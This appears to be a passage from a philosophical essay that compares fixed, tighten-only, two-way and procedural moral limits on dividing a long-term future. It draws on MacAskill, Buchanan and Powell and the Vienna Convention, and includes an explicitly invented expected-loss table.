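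If the abolition of slavery could easily have failed, people today may be tolerating some equally serious wrong that no campaign has yet exposed. That supports letting later generations add to the limits. But people might also lose a conviction they acquired partly by luck, which supports making the existing limits hard to remove.

The limits are most likely to omit wrongs whose victims cannot campaign. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people kill some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organize or strike. Future engineers might also design digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it. If Elizabeth Anderson is right that the powerful rarely recognize an injustice until its victims force them to listen, people could overlook a wrong to such minds for a very long time.

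In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they feel safe and have enough to live on. War, disease and scarcity tend to narrow that concern again, and so can a demagogue who convinces people that a harmless minority threatens them. If they are right, a society is most likely to remove a sound limit during an emergency, when the limit matters most. But Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress when people drop a mistaken prohibition, such as the old condemnation of lending at interest. A system that could never relax its limits would prevent that kind of progress.

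### The case for fixed limits

Someone can want fixed limits without believing that today's morality is complete. The list could be very short, perhaps only a ban on creating beings in order to torture them and a few similar bans, and later generations could decide everything else.

The best argument for fixing these limits is that even a very small risk of repeal adds up. If a sound limit had a 0.1 percent chance of repeal in each century, it would have about a 63 percent chance of being repealed at least once in 100,000 years. One repeal might be permanent if the group responsible used it to entrench itself. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving one's values open to replacement can seem reckless when a fascist regime might replace them.

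A fixed list of limits may omit wrongs that the people who write it do not recognize. If European governments had drawn one up in 1713, they would almost certainly have left out the slave trade, which Britain and Spain were then confirming by treaty. Later governments could still have banned the trade by ordinary agreement, but any two of them could have released each other from the ban. Some limits are also safer to fix than others. A fixed ban on torture for entertainment is unlikely to be a mistake, but a fixed definition of which beings can suffer could easily be one.

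### The case for limits that only tighten

Under this rule, later generations could add limits but never remove or relax one. It is attractive because moral reform has often meant noticing victims whom earlier people ignored. It would have let abolitionists add slavery to the list of 1713, and it would protect the ban from later attempts to bring slavery back. Potential victims would also gain some security, since no future majority could vote away their existing protections.

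But, as with peremptory norms, it is not always clear which changes tighten a limit. Suppose a later generation forbids anyone to create a new mind without that mind's consent. Nobody can consent before existing, so the rule would end the creation of new minds, even though it sounds like a protection for the vulnerable. For a total utilitarian, this could be one of the worst mistakes in history, because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives and nobody could repeal it.

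Mistakes would also accumulate. If each round of revision had a 10 percent chance of adding a bad limit, ten rounds would have about a 65 percent chance of adding at least one. Groups could exploit the rule too, by presenting a ban on a rival's way of life as the protection of some value. A system that only tightens could turn a short list of minimum limits into the more extensive lock-in that MacAskill fears.

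### The case for revision in both directions

The argument for letting limits be added or repealed is that the people who write them and the people who revise them can both be wrong. A demanding procedure would be meant to make mistaken revisions rare. It might require nearly all the founding groups to approve a repeal in two votes a century apart, so that one war or panic could not decide the matter. Adding a limit could be somewhat easier. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention is similarly demanding, although it sets no waiting period.

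Groups might be able to agree on such a procedure early on. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection. People may therefore agree now to a fair procedure that they would reject once they knew it would go against them.

The main weakness is that votes may stop being a good test of opinion. If groups can design new citizens, as MacAskill expects, a group that wanted to repeal the ban on torture could create billions of voters who agreed, and a waiting period would only give it more time to do so. Counting each founding group equally, whatever its population, would prevent this. But it would also leave power with whichever groups happened to be there at the start, and give newly created minds no vote on the limits that protect them.

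### The case for limits on procedure alone

MacAskill seems most sympathetic to procedural limits. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he prefers "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" values if lock-in is going to happen anyway, but thinks removing the risk of lock-in would be better still. An article in the British magazine Prospect supports this emphasis on principles that can help a society improve its views, such as reason, reflection and empathy, over fixed answers to particular moral questions.

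Procedural limits might forbid anyone from seizing all power, suppressing debate or stopping people from leaving a community. Groups that disagree about what makes a life good could still accept these rules, because each expects to win some arguments and wants protection if it loses. The rules would also preserve people's ability to find omissions and mistakes.

One objection is that these limits are not neutral. The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* observes that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, which future generations might regret. A religious community that believes open debate endangers souls would not see a rule protecting debate as merely procedural. The objection does not defeat the position, since any arrangement for sharing the future has to favour some values, but it does show that procedural limits do not avoid moral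 disagreement.

A worse problem is that procedures protect only those who can use them. A group could hold free debates and fair elections while running a galaxy of minds in agony that could neither vote nor leave. Requiring a right to leave would not fix this, because the group could design those minds never to want to leave. Any minimum should probably include some protection for debate and dissent, because without it nobody could tell whether the other limits were right. But procedural rules alone would permit the bargain that made a minimum seem necessary.

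### An illustration with invented numbers

We can compare the first three positions by calculating their expected losses. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that today's limits omit a wrong that would reduce value by 10 units. With fixed limits, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10, or 3 units.

Revision corrects 60 percent of omissions, which reduces that loss to 1.2. But it has a 0.1 chance of adding a mistaken limit, which would cause a loss of *L*. If people can only tighten the limits, the mistake stays, so the expected loss is 1.2 + 0.1*L*. Two-way revision reverses half of these mistakes, but it has a chance *r* of removing a sound limit, which would cause a loss of 20. Its expected loss is 1.2 + 0.05*L* + 20*r*.

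| Cost of a mistaken limit (*L*) | Chance of losing a sound limit (*r*) | Fixed | Tightening only | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | **1.7** | 3.45 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 3 | 3.2 | **2.6** |
| 20 | 0.1 | **3** | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Limits that can only tighten do best in the first case, because mistaken limits do little harm and repeal is risky. In the second case, mistakes do serious harm and the repeal procedure is reliable, so it is best to let limits loosen as well as tighten. When mistakes do serious harm and the procedure is unreliable, it is best not to revise the limits at all.

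Tightening beats fixed limits whenever *L* is below 18. Two-way revision beats tightening only when *r* is below *L*/400, which is 1.25 percent if *L* is 5 and 5 percent if *L* is 20. The case for two-way revision therefore depends on a demanding procedure.

The calculation favours fixed limits in one respect, because it leaves out the chance that a limit on today's list is mistaken. Suppose the list might contain one mistaken limit that causes a loss of 20, and that two-way revision would reverse it half the time. Two-way revision would then do better than fixed limits in the third case if the chance of such a mistake were above 12 percent. Someone who thinks past generations often banned harmless things might well put the chance higher.

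Adding procedural limits to the table requires another number, the chance that a group would commit a wrong that a sound limit would have forbidden. If that wrong caused a loss of 20, a chance above 15 percent would by itself produce a larger expected loss than fixed limits do. Nobody can estimate any of these quantities well for the distant future. The example mainly helps people who disagree about the four positions find out whether they disagree about how bad mistakes would be or about how far to trust future decision-makers.

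### Would anyone trust the bargains?

If limits can move, a group might accept a bargain and then lose what it bargained for. Suppose the total utilitarians give up the Milky Way in return for the other galaxies, where they plan to run vast numbers of happy digital workers. A thousand years later, a new limit forbids creating minds that cannot refuse to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligent AI will make contracts iron-clad, so that groups can trade without trusting each other, but a contract cannot be completely iron-clad if a later limit can void it.

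The Vienna Convention's rules for new peremptory norms would help somewhat. Under a rule like Article 71, the utilitarians would owe nothing for workers they created while this was allowed, but they would have to release those who still existed. Under a rule like Article 44, the division of galaxies could survive without the plan for workers only if the plan was not an essential basis of the utilitarians' consent, and it probably was. Ending the whole bargain would revive their claim to a Milky Way already full of other people's descendants, while keeping the division would leave them with galaxies they could no longer use as they intended.

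The utilitarians might also suspect the majority of opportunism. After taking the Milky Way, the majority could support a new limit because it disliked the deal, much as Western delegates at Vienna feared that governments would discover a peremptory norm to escape a treaty. Independent judges, as under Article 66, could check whether the groups had followed the agreed procedure and whether the limit covered the workers, but they could do little about a majority that had followed the procedure for bad reasons.

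Compensation might do more. Ord suggests that the parties to a moral trade put money in escrow, which either would forfeit by breaking the deal. The groups dividing the galaxies could similarly set aside resources for whoever lost most from a later limit. They could also account for the risk when bargaining. If the utilitarians valued their galaxies at 100 and saw a 5 percent chance of losing half that value, the risk would reduce their expected value by 2.5, and they should still accept any bargain that would otherwise leave them better off by more than 2.5. Movable limits would therefore rule out some bargains but probably not most of the valuable ones, unless the groups expected frequent or unpredictable changes.

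### Choices that nobody can take back

The analogy with international law is weakest where a choice about the future is irreversible. States that recognize a wrong late can still free slaves, end a treaty or pay compensation, though they cannot help those who have died. A civilization that launched spacecraft towards distant galaxies at nearly the speed of light could not catch up with them if it later changed its mind about what they should build. If the settlers could also defend whatever they reached, a new limit would have no effect there.

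International law also leaves room for disobedience. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica broke the law of their time, and their revolts helped to end slavery. An AGI that enforced a constitution perfectly would prevent revolts against unjust provisions as well as just ones. All four positions assume that people could still recognize a wrong limit and press to change it, but perfect enforcement might prevent the conflict through which they would learn that the limit was wrong.

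A right to revise the limits is worth little after an irreversible choice, so the timing of the choice matters more than the rule for amendment. Groups could divide the galaxies provisionally, for example by granting claims that expire unless the others renew them, and postpone any launch they could not recall. Waiting is also dangerous, since one group might use the time to seize power or launch first. But even after a thousand years, a group could still lose its claim under a limit that nobody had thought of when the claim began. If it had already settled its galaxies, it might keep them whatever anyone later decided.
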